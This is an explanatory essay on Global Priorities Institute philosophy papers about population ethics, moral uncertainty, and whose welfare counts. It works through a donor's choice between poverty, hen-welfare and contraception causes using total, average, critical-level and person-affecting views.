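# Population ethics, moral uncertainty and welfare in the Global Priorities Institute's working papers

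## The Global Priorities Institute and the questions behind ranking causes

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The history on its website gives no reason for the closure. GPI described its mission as work on unresolved questions for people who want to do good "in impartial terms", which means roughly that a stranger's interests count as much as a neighbour's.

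Philanthropists funded the institute. In *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), the University of Oxford thanked Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy put its share at £2,410,953 over five years on its grant page, *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy tries to give as effectively as it can, so the institute was partly working on a problem that its funder also faced. The first director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, hoped for a world that routinely sets its priorities by evidence and reason, the University of Oxford reported in *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her in 2023 and, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credited Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists around the subject.

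Nine people wrote or co-wrote most of the institute's philosophy that bears on ranking causes. Greaves and William MacAskill worked on population ethics and moral uncertainty, and MacAskill co-wrote the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Andreas Mogensen wrote about suffering, duties not to harm, and beings that might matter without being conscious. Teruji Thomas and Christian Tarsney studied the structure of theories of value, and Elliott Thornley studied the view that creating happy people is morally neutral. Bradford Saad and Adam Bales wrote about what humans might owe to AI systems, and Jacob Barrett wrote about politics and moral disagreement.

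The Global Priorities Institute's *All GPI working papers* has 111 entries, two of them early versions of other papers on the list. The institute also published work by outsiders, including Emma Curran at Cambridge, Karri Heikkinen at University College London, Theron Pummer at St Andrews and Andrew Lee at Toronto. Inclusion in the series therefore does not mean that the institute endorsed a paper's conclusions, and even its staff disagreed with one another. Much of the series concerns the far future, AI risk or economics, but a smaller group of papers matters to anyone choosing a cause today, whatever they believe about the far future.

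### One donor, three causes

Suppose a donor has £10,000 to give to one of three projects. In made-up numbers, a poverty programme would save the lives of two small children, a farm-animal campaign would get 20,000 hens out of cages, and a project that hands out contraceptives would prevent fifty unplanned births. Better data on costs and effects would help her, but even with perfect data she might not know which to pick.

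The donor must first choose how to count lives that would not otherwise exist. The contraceptive project clearly raises this question, and Greaves lists condom distribution among her examples in *Population axiology* (2017). Saving lives raises it too, because a child who survives may go on to have children. To answer it, the donor needs an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than which. An axiology can rank a world with one more happy child above a world without that child, yet leave open whether anyone ought to have the child.

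Axiologies of this kind work with welfare levels. A welfare level measures how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, and zero marks the line between lives worth living and lives not worth living. An excellent life might score 80, a life barely worth living 1, and a life of nearly constant pain −20. For a population of n people whose average welfare is w, the three best-known theories give these values:

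- The total view: n × w.
- The average view: w.
- A critical-level view: n × (w − c), where c is a fixed level that a life must exceed before adding it improves the world.

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 80, and one person with a welfare of 10 is added without affecting anyone else. The total rises from 800 to 810, so the addition is an improvement on the total view. The average falls from 80 to about 73.6, so it is a loss on the average view. It is also a loss on a critical-level view with the level set at 20, because the score falls from 600 to 590. If the new person's welfare is 50 instead, the critical-level score rises to 630, making the addition an improvement.

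The usual reason for subtracting 20 points from every life is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because ten billion people at 80 have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people at 1 have a total of a trillion. On the critical-level view, each life at 1 scores −19, so adding such lives makes things worse. But a trillion people at 21 still score a trillion, which beats the 600 billion scored by the ten billion excellent lives. As Greaves points out, how bad that is depends on how good a life just above the critical level is.

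The average view avoids the conclusion but violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. A new life at 50 raises the average if everyone else is at 40 and lowers it if everyone else is at 60. Because population axiologies cover everyone who ever lives, the donor would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before she could say whether one more birth this year was good. She would not need to know this on total and critical-level views, which satisfy separability.

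She may also feel that the exercise has the wrong starting point. On person-affecting views, an outcome's moral importance depends on how it affects particular people. People who hold these views often say, with the philosopher Jan Narveson, that we are "neutral about making happy people". On such a view, if the fifty lives would have been good, the births add nothing to the total, and only the benefit to the parents counts.

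None of these positions comes free. Greaves finds a serious objection to each, and she reports theorems proving that no axiology can satisfy every member of certain short lists of attractive conditions. GPI's authors took up different parts of the problem:

- Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, looks for a full theory on which people ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones.
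- Thornley argues against critical levels in *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term* (2024), and against person-affecting views in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) and *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024).
- Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds* (2020), ask how far the average view and its relatives still differ from additive views in practice when a great many people lie beyond the reach of the choice.

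The example of the hens also involves a second choice, about whose welfare counts. A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go well or badly. Most people think a hen is a welfare subject and a bicycle is not. A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, and it may be possible to have moral standing without being a welfare subject, or the reverse. In *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* (2024), Mogensen argues that some beings with no capacity for consciousness may be welfare subjects, and in *Once more, without feeling* (2025) that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if it had no welfare. Adam Bradley and Saad extend the discussion to AI systems in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* (2024).

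A donor who is sure that hens matter morally must still decide how much their suffering weighs against happiness elsewhere. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument that no amount of happiness could make up for suffering of a certain depth. If that is right, a donor cannot treat a cause that relieves agony as interchangeable with one that spreads contentment.

So far the donor has only ranked outcomes, and many moral philosophers think this leaves something out. Non-consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on more than how good its results are. A common example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one for his organs, but must not do so. Greaves notes that non-consequentialists still need an axiology, because nearly all of them give some weight to how good outcomes are.

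The donor's third choice is how much weight to give non-consequentialist views. If the hen campaign will put some farm workers out of work, a consequentialist counts their lost wages as a cost like any other. A non-consequentialist may hold the donor more responsible for a loss she helps to cause than for one she fails to prevent. In *The paralysis argument* (2019), MacAskill and Mogensen ask what happens to that distinction if we take the remote effects of everyday acts seriously.

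Some non-consequentialists also limit how far small benefits add up. Suppose the poverty charity could spend the £10,000 on curing a mild headache for each of a million people. Someone who simply adds up benefits must at least check whether a million headaches outweigh two children's lives. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, starts from a view called Partial Aggregation. On this view, no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death, but a large enough number of somewhat less serious harms, perhaps lost legs, might. Francis asks how to extend the view to risks, which matters to charities because much of their spending goes on slightly reducing each person's risk.

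The donor is probably still uncertain about all of these questions, so her fourth choice is how to act under that uncertainty. Suppose her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.9 in a humans-only theory and 0.1 in a theory that also counts hens. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. Suppose the poverty programme scores 10 on both theories, while the hen campaign scores 0 on the humans-only theory and 200 on the hen-counting theory. Weighted by her credences, the poverty programme averages 10 and the hen campaign averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she therefore funds the hen campaign, although she thinks it 90% likely that hens do not count. If she follows the theory she thinks most likely, she funds the poverty programme. If she splits the money by credence, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant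 think is intuitively attractive in many such cases, she gives £9,000 to the poverty programme and £1,000 to the hen campaign.

The result of the weighted sum depends on the figure of 200. That figure rests on an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement that a difference between options matters more on one moral theory than a difference does on another, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the two. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore an alternative in which the theories bargain, as if each had a representative inside the donor's head. Barrett and Andreas Schmidt, in *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (2021), consider this kind of uncertainty in politics, where a government must justify what it does to people who disagree.

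### From working paper to journal article

The Global Priorities Institute described the working papers in its series as "draft original research articles". Authors circulate working papers so that others can read and criticise them. If an article is refereed, a journal's editor also sends it to specialists, usually without telling them who wrote it, and may reject it or demand changes on their advice. In philosophy, a referee's approval means that the argument deserves an answer, and referees often recommend papers whose conclusions they reject.

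| Paper | Authors | Working paper | Question | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* | Thomas | 2019 | Must we avoid creating bad lives but not create good ones? | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2023 |
| *The paralysis argument* | MacAskill and Mogensen | 2019 | Do rules against doing harm forbid almost everything? | *Philosophers' Imprint*, 2021 |
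| *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* | Cotton-Barratt and Greaves | 2019 | Should rival theories bargain? | *Journal of Moral Philosophy* 21, 2023 or 2024 |
| *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds* | Tarsney and Thomas | 2020 | Does the average view differ in practice from additive views? | *Ergo*, 2024 |
| *Moral uncertainty and public justification* | Barrett and Schmidt | 2021 | What may a state do when people are morally unsure? | *Philosophers' Imprint*, 2024 |
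| *The weight of suffering* | Mogensen | 2022 | Can happiness always make up for suffering? | *Journal of Philosophy* 121, 2024 |
| *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term* | Thornley | 2024 | What counts as one life when each life loses a constant? | *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* 103, 2025 |
| *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* | Thornley | 2024 | Can these views cope when a choice settles who exists? | *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, forthcoming |
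| *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* | Thornley | 2024 | Can they cope when one person splits into two? | *Ergo* 13, 2026 |
| *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* | Bradley and Saad | 2024 | Does making AI safe conflict with treating it well? | *Analytic Philosophy*, accepted by 2025 |
| *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* | Mogensen | 2024 | Can a being without consciousness have welfare? | *Philosophical Studies* 183, 2025 |
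| *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* | Francis | 2024 | How do limits on adding up apply to risks? | None known |
| *Once more, without feeling* | Mogensen | 2025 | Can autonomy alone give moral standing? | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* 111, 2025 |

Journals have published ten of these thirteen papers and accepted two more, which leaves only Francis's as a working paper. The series as a whole had a lower publication rate. GPI's final publication list still gave 25 philosophy papers only as GPI working papers, though it is out of date for at least five of them. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, lists journals for both of Thornley's papers on person-affecting views and for three papers by Mogensen: the one on desire-fulfilment, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (*Synthese*, 2025) and *Welfare and felt duration* (forthcoming in *Noûs*).

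GPI's dates also need care. The bargaining paper was among the first in the series, and the *Global Priorities Institute* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists a post about it from 8 August 2019. GPI's website now numbers it 2-2023, which suggests a date four years too late, and a reader may see it cited as Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023). PhilPeople dates the journal version to 2023, while a library catalogue lists it as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). *Population ethical intuitions*, a set of nine experiments by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, appears in GPI's list among papers from the winter of 2023–24, although the journal *Cognition* published it in 2022.

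*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short piece on population ethics, never went through the series. It appeared in the journal *Utilitas* in 2021, with Greaves, MacAskill and Tarsney among its many authors. They argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. The Population Wellbeing Initiative, a group at the University of Texas at Austin, where Tarsney later worked, says in *New to PWI's Research?* that it led the statement.

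Citation figures add little to this record. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for *The Weight of Suffering* lists works that cite the paper but is undated, and the numbers beside titles on PhilPeople are not citation counts. A dated count would measure attention, but it would not distinguish philosophers who build on an argument from those who cite it to refute it. It would also favour a paper from 2019 over one from 2024 because people have had longer to read it.

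## How to value adding people to the world

The donor can choose from several theories when she asks whether preventing fifty births is a gain or a loss, and each has something in its favour. On the total view, a person's welfare counts the same whoever they are and whenever they live. The average view fits the thought that a crowded, mediocre world is no better than a small, flourishing one. On a critical-level view, adding a barely tolerable life is no gain, and the donor can still ignore how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Person-affecting views fit the thought that a couple who choose to have no children have wronged nobody.

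### Why some attractive principle has to go

The philosopher Michael Huemer adapted an argument from Parfit that shows why these attractions are hard to combine. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 80, and the world changes in two steps:

1. Everyone rises to 81, and 100 new people appear with a welfare of 5. The original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement.
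2. All 200 people move to 44. The total rises from 8,600 to 8,800, the average rises from 43 to 44, and inequality disappears. This looks like an improvement too.

If each step makes things better, then a population of 200 people at welfare level 44 is better than one of 100 people at level 80. Repeating the steps with ever larger groups leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

On the total view, both steps and the conclusion hold. On the average view, adding the newcomers makes things worse, because it cuts the average from 80 to 43. But if the average is −50, adding people who suffer at −20 is an improvement on this view, because it raises the average. On a critical-level view with the level at 20, adding the newcomers also makes things worse, since the score falls from 6,000 to 4,600. But this view ranks 1,000 people with lives worth living at 15 (a score of −5,000) below 100 people in misery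 at −20 (a score of −4,000). Philosophers call this kind of result a Sadistic Conclusion.

In the doctoral thesis *Papers in Population Ethics*, Thornley (2023) describes another response. Lexical views rank some goods, perhaps autonomy and meaning, above any quantity of lesser goods such as sensual pleasure, so no number of lives containing only the lesser goods can outweigh one excellent life. The problem is that, somewhere on the scale between these two kinds of life, a single life may have to be better than any number of lives that are only slightly worse.

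Greaves reports impossibility theorems showing that no theory escapes problems of this kind. Each theorem proves that no theory can satisfy every condition on a short list, but leaves open which condition is false. The conditions all seem undeniable, such as that making everyone better off and equally well off is an improvement. Gustaf Arrhenius's six theorems are the most prominent. Thornley notes that all six assume we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps, which lexical views deny. Thornley then proves versions about risky choices that don't need this assumption.

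### The 2021 statement

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which many philosophers had for decades assumed a theory must avoid. They also agreed that other properties of a theory may be decisive, and that we should not doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles lead to the conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view.

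They agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition because people grasp huge numbers poorly and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others take the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, or doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. Still others point out that the enormous population may never be a real option, so a theory that implies the conclusion could still be a sensible guide to real choices.

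Some readers objected that the statement adds signatures but no new argument. They said that thirty other philosophers could sign the opposite, and that a junior researcher might drop a good idea because eminent people had called the topic overworked. The objection is largely right about the arguments, which the statement summarises and mostly credits to earlier work. But the signatures are evidence that specialists who disagree about much else reject the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so the requirement is not common ground in the field. A donor therefore needs a further reason to dismiss the total view besides its implying the Repugnant Conclusion, though the statement gives her no new reason to accept the view.

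Zuber and colleagues summarise an argument that is also a problem for the total view's rivals. They note that similarly repugnant conclusions follow when a choice adds lives to a population it does not otherwise affect, and that even the average view does not avoid them in such cases.

### The average view in a crowded universe

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) explains why this happens. It starts with 10¹⁰ people, all at welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them at 1 and add n people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better if n is large enough. On the average view, raising everyone is always better, because it gives an average of 2, while adding people keeps the average below 1.5.

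Now add 10¹³ beings whom the choice does not affect and whose welfare averages 0, and set n at 10¹¹:

| | Total welfare | Number of beings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise everyone to 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.001 × 10¹³ | about 0.002 |
| Add 10¹¹ people at 1.5 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.011 × 10¹³ | about 0.016 |

Adding people is now better on the average view too. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that, with a large enough background population, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view does, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare, c.

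The proof starts by scoring the affected people as a critical-level view would, by summing each person's w − c. The average for the whole world exceeds c by that score divided by the number of beings in the world. When the background is vast, the number of beings is nearly the same whichever option we choose, so the option with the higher score also has the higher average. The theorem includes a formula for how large the background must be. In this example, the formula gives about 4.3 billion, less than half the number of people already there.

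Real backgrounds are probably far larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume, as a low estimate, that 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth die each year. That makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Someone who thinks a mouse should count for less than a human can weight each animal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, which still leaves about 10¹³. Past humans alone number about 10¹¹. Tarsney and Thomas think average welfare is probably near zero and perhaps negative, because most small animals die young.

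If so, the average view behaves much like the total view for our donor, and preventing fifty good lives counts as a loss. If she counts only humans, the critical level is roughly the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived, so the answer depends on how good those lives were.

"Large enough" depends on the choice, however. Tarsney and Thomas test this by asking how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They set present welfare at 1, future welfare at 2 and the risk at one half. On a critical-level view with the level at 0, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth about 0.02 units of welfare per living person. On the average view it is worth:

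- about 0.000000002 units with no background population;
- about 0.000004 units with a background of 10¹³;
- about 0.02 units with a background of 10²⁰.

With a background population of 10¹³, the most cautious estimate, preventing the catastrophe therefore matters about 2,000 times more on the average view than it would with no background population, but about 5,000 times less than on the critical-level view. In that middle range, its importance grows with the size of the background population and would hardly change if the future population were even larger.

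The result also fails for some theories. One of them, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, gives each person's welfare less weight the better off they are compared with others. With a large background population, it gives extreme priority to the worse off. Adding one excellent life slightly below the best in the background can then do harm that no number of even better lives would make up for. The theorems do not cover person-affecting views.

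A defender of the average view could avoid this problem by counting only beings whom we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who both accept this rule and know all the facts can end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had. The rule would also leave some of the background population in the count, because most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century.

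This is a problem for anyone who chose the average view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the average welfare of the background population is zero, then for any group of excellent lives, it would be better to add some larger group of lives barely worth living. If that average is positive, adding miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of lives worth living. The total view has only the first implication, and a view with a fixed positive critical level has only the second.

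### Thornley's case against person-affecting views

Person-affecting views might seem to avoid all this by refusing to count extra happy lives as a gain. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley aims to refute every view on which, other things being equal, we may create happy people but need not. The argument begins with a choice between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating a different person, Bobby, at welfare 100:

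1. A person-affecting view either permits creating Amy (a "narrow" view) or requires creating Bobby (a "wide" view).
2. Narrow views have an unacceptable implication once we add the option of creating both people at welfare 10.
3. Wide views make right and wrong depend on things that do not matter morally.
4. Therefore no person-affecting view is true, and we are sometimes required to create happy people.

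In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley (posting as EJT, 2024) explains the premise about narrow views using three options: create Amy alone at welfare 1, create Bobby alone at 100, or create both at 10. If creating Amy alone is still permissible when all three are available, we are allowed to pass over an option that is better for her, good for Bobby and perfectly equal. If creating both is permissible, we are allowed to cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create a second mediocre life. If creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice, then adding the option to create both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before, even though the added option would itself be wrong to choose.

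Suppose one lever creates Amy and another prevents Bobby's existence. On a wide view, pulling either lever alone is permissible, since we may create a happy person or decline to. If the view also permits pulling one after the other, it permits a result that it forbids when the levers are tied together. If it forbids the sequence, what a person may do now depends on their past choices. For example, a woman who once declined to have a very happy child might now be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one.

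A reader on the EA Forum thought wide views could accept this dependence on past choices. In the reader's example, a man believes his only remaining sperm will produce a child blind in one eye. He has the child, and the clinic then finds a healthy batch. The reader saw nothing wrong with his stopping at one child and called the outcome bad luck. That is persuasive when the second chance is a surprise, but Thornley's cases still pose the problem when the parent knows about both choices in advance. The dilemma therefore seems harder for wide views than the reader allowed, though some philosophers may find dependence on past choices easier to accept than a duty to create happy people.

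The fission paper instead challenges the appeal of person-affecting views. Thornley imagines that surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, producing Lefty and Righty. If they don't operate, Anna has a life at welfare level 80. If they do, she has welfare of 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 after it.

1. A person-affecting view must treat Lefty and Righty as extra people, as partly extra, or as not extra.
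2. If they are wholly or partly extra, the view can permit or even require us to refuse an operation that is better for Anna and good for everyone else. It then hardly deserves the name "person-affecting".
3. If they are not extra, their welfare counts in full. Splitting people with wonderful lives into enough branches barely worth living then becomes an improvement, much as in the Repugnant Conclusion.
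4. Therefore person-affecting views have little advantage over views that count everyone's welfare alike.

The argument works only if the operation is good for Anna and the splitting version of the Repugnant Conclusion is about as bad as the original. Thornley supports the first claim by reasoning that surviving as Lefty alone would be good for her, and that Righty's existence cannot turn that success into a failure. Against the second, a defender can answer that Anna at least gets something in return, whereas in Parfit's case the benefits go to strangers. Thornley replies that the people on the mediocre branches matter too, but admits to having "run out of arguments" on a related case about sacrifice for the far future. Readers who think it matters a great deal who receives the benefit can reasonably resist this argument, though they would still face the non-identity dilemma.

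### Pummer's alternative

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) tries to keep the person-affecting idea by distinguishing requiring reasons from permitting reasons. A requiring reason can make it wrong not to do something, while a permitting reason can only make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise be wrong. On Pummer's view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, but the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it.

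This explains why we may have happy children without being obliged to, even though every life contains some pain. It also handles many choices between possible people. Suppose two possible children would be equally happy, but one would have a painful illness. Pummer can say that we ought to have the healthy child, even though the sick child's life would also be worth living.

Pummer's proposal gives less guidance when the lives differ only in happiness. If Amy and Bobby would both live without suffering, there seems to be no requiring reason to create Bobby, so the proposal again faces Thornley's problem for narrow views. If Amy would suffer and Bobby would not, the case with the levers is a problem, because Amy's happiness may permit creating her and nothing requires creating Bobby afterwards. The proposal is more attractive than refusing to count future happiness at all, but it does not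 obviously escape the dilemma.

### How many lives is that?

Thornley also argues against critical-level views and their relatives, critical-range views. A critical-range view uses every level within a range, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher at all of them. Thornley calls both kinds "critical-set views". Because they subtract a constant from each life, they need to know where one life stops and another begins:

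1. On a critical-set view, the value of a population depends on whether two stretches of experience belong to the same life.
2. Whether they do may be a matter of all or nothing, or of degree, and it may or may not require unbroken continuity.
3. Every combination has implausible results.
4. Therefore we should move some confidence from critical-set views to the total view.

To test the all-or-nothing option, Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of an invented person, Leah. Emile has welfare 5 before entering, and whoever walks out has welfare 4. With a critical level of 4, the outcome has a value of (5 + 4) − 4 = 5 if this is all one life, and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it is two. So at some point, replacing a few more cells would cut the value by four-fifths, though nobody's experiences would be noticeably different.

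Letting the subtraction grow gradually removes the jump, but the value of adding a person can then depend on facts about ancient Egyptians again. If a scientist could make a copy of Tutankhamun, the value of doing so would depend on how closely the copy resembled him, perhaps even on whether Tutankhamun liked honey. That would be a problem for defenders of critical levels, such as the economist Walter Bossert, because one of the theory's main attractions was that it didn't require research into ancient lives.

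Requiring unbroken continuity solves the problem of the pharaoh. But suppose people with wonderful lives repeatedly stop existing for an instant. Each return counts as a new life and triggers another subtraction, so with enough interruptions their world scores worse than one full of misery. Fission, in which one life splits into several branches, also causes problems. If each split triggers a subtraction, a family of happy branches can score worse than awful lives. If splits trigger no subtraction, enough branches barely worth living outweigh any population of wonderful lives.

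Ordinary births and deaths do not raise these puzzles, so a donor could use a critical level without ever facing them. Thornley's argument still has some force against the truth of the theory, because it seems implausible that so much value could depend on a few brain cells. But the total view still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and someone who finds that intolerable may prefer to accept what a critical level implies about blinking people.

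### What most people think

Nearly all these arguments reach a conclusion that the author expects readers to find absurd. *Population ethical intuitions*, by Caviola, David Althaus, Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin, examines what people without a theory to defend think. Across nine experiments, 5,776 participants judged imaginary populations that differed in size and in how happy or unhappy their members were.

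Participants thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They therefore gave suffering extra weight, but far less than Mogensen does when he argues that no amount of happiness could make up for some suffering. They cared about both total and average welfare. They even preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised its average welfare. Their preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

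Participants also thought it good, rather than neutral, to create happy people, and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against philosophers who defend Narveson's slogan as common sense. It is compatible with Pummer's view, though, since people can think an act good without thinking it a duty.

Surveys of this kind can test a philosopher's claim that "we all think" something when the only evidence is the views of a few colleagues. They can also show which judgements survive reflection and so deserve more trust. They cannot settle which principle to give up when several popular ones conflict, and a majority may share the errors about large numbers that Zuber and colleagues describe. The finding that people value new happy lives carries less weight because participants in the same experiments were also willing to add suffering people to a miserable world.

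## Whose welfare counts: animals, AI systems and the weight of suffering

No title on the Global Priorities Institute's list of working papers is specifically about animals. A donor who wants to know how much 20,000 caged hens matter must therefore work it out from papers on more general questions, such as how to weigh suffering against happiness and what a being needs to have welfare.

### Can happiness make up for a tortured life?

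In "The weight of suffering", Mogensen compares tortured lives with mildly bad lives, which fall only just short of being worth living. The argument has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
2. Whatever good lives we add to the world, adding enough mildly bad lives alongside them makes the world worse overall.

It also uses separability, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

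If a million tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, then given separability, transitivity and completeness, even one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If one tortured life were instead no worse than, say, 1,000 mildly bad lives, separability and transitivity would let us add more lives to each side. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2,000 mildly bad ones, and a million would be no worse than a billion, which contradicts the original premise.

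The second premise implies that, however many blissful lives are added, also adding some number of mildly bad lives would make the whole addition a loss. Adding one tortured life instead of those mildly bad lives would be even worse. So no amount of happiness for other people can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen examines what accepting or avoiding this conclusion would commit us to, without endorsing it. Accepting it seems to require welcoming extinction, because the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Mogensen gives two reasons why this might not follow. We could define a tortured life as one so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever live it. The conclusion is also only about which outcomes are better, so we might have strong reasons of another kind to preserve humanity.

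Some philosophers think we already believe the conclusion. They point to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and to readers' sympathy for the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks those readers are reacting to a wrong done to the child. The citizens who leave do nothing to help her, so they are probably refusing to be complicit. Mogensen would not react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness did not depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness.

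Rejecting the structural principles does not help much. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and giving up separability would make the ancient Egyptians relevant again. Giving up completeness is more plausible, but the remaining principles still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be a tiny fraction of the 10²⁸ future people in one estimate Mogensen cites.

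Someone who rejects the first premise can say that, for any number of people in agony, some much larger number of mildly bad lives would be worse. The total view implies this Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers find it very hard to believe, though Bossert and two co-authors see nothing repugnant in it. Another option is to say that neither population is better and that they are not equally good. But then immediate extinction would still be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

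Anyone who rejects the second premise must accept that some lives are so good that adding them can justify any number of mildly bad lives. A lexical version of the total view has this result. It gives each life one score for the goods it ranks highest and another for lesser goods and bads, and it compares the second totals only when the first are equal. Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a mildly bad life scores (0, −1). Adding one excellent life and a trillion mildly bad ones changes the total by (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which counts as an improvement. This conclusion is hard to believe, and Thornley's objection to lexical views applies here too.

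### Ants, fish and chickens

The second premise matters for ranking causes because almost all welfare subjects are animals, and a great many of their lives may be mildly bad. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any time. A cod may produce a million young or more, almost all of which die before they can breed. A life of short struggle and painful death may well not be worth living. But it may be only mildly bad, because it is so short and so young a fish may be barely conscious.

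If the second premise is true, enough lives like these could outweigh all the good in the world. If it is false, an optimist can say that no number of them outweighs the best human lives. Two people could agree on every fact about ants and still disagree about whether the world is good on balance. The facts are also uncertain, and Mogensen notes that some researchers doubt that suffering predominates in nature.

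Chickens raised for meat are a difficult case. Farms typically slaughter them at four to eight weeks old, and one study found that about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk nonetheless judge that the average meat chicken in the United States has a life worth living, and Mogensen expects that if they are wrong, they are not far wrong. But Norwood and Lusk rate the welfare of caged laying hens, the kind our donor could help, below zero. Rejecting the second premise would give her a reason to ignore those hens only if she also thought their lives were just mildly bad.

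The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, disputes the link between extinction and the belief that no happiness makes up for a tortured life. Someone can hold this belief and also think that killing people or frustrating their wishes is bad in itself, so a violent end to humanity might still be worse than survival. Humanity might also abolish suffering or reduce the number of wild animals. If all sentient life died out, it might evolve again and suffer for hundreds of millions of years. But the Center doubts that extinction would be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children.

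Most of these replies show that the conclusion does not by itself imply that we should end the world, a point Mogensen had partly conceded. They do not help with the case of a peaceful and permanent end that everyone had chosen. For that case, the Center questions the intuition itself, suggesting that evolution may have biased us in favour of existence. The dispute therefore comes down to whether an empty world would be worse than one that is blissful except for a single tortured person, and both sides have little besides intuition to settle it.

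The Center also complains that Mogensen calls the implications of accepting the conclusion "disturbing" but not those of rejecting it. The complaint is fair, because someone who rejects the conclusion may have to say that enough happiness could make up for the worst torture imaginable, which is far worse than what the child in Omelas suffers.

### Does a pain that feels longer matter more?

To compare the welfare of a bird, a human and a computer program, we also need a way to measure how long a pain lasts. A light that flickers more than about 60 times a second looks steady to a human. The limit is 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, at least 200 for some insects, and only 15 for the leatherback turtle. This may mean that a flycatcher experiences more subjective time per minute than we do. If subjective time is what counts, a minute of its pain could matter more than twice as much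 as an equally intense minute of ours. A digital mind on fast hardware might experience several lifetimes in a few hours.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen accepts that felt time may vary but doubts that felt time matters in itself. On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us, as some people report happening during car accidents. But a pain does not seem any worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster.

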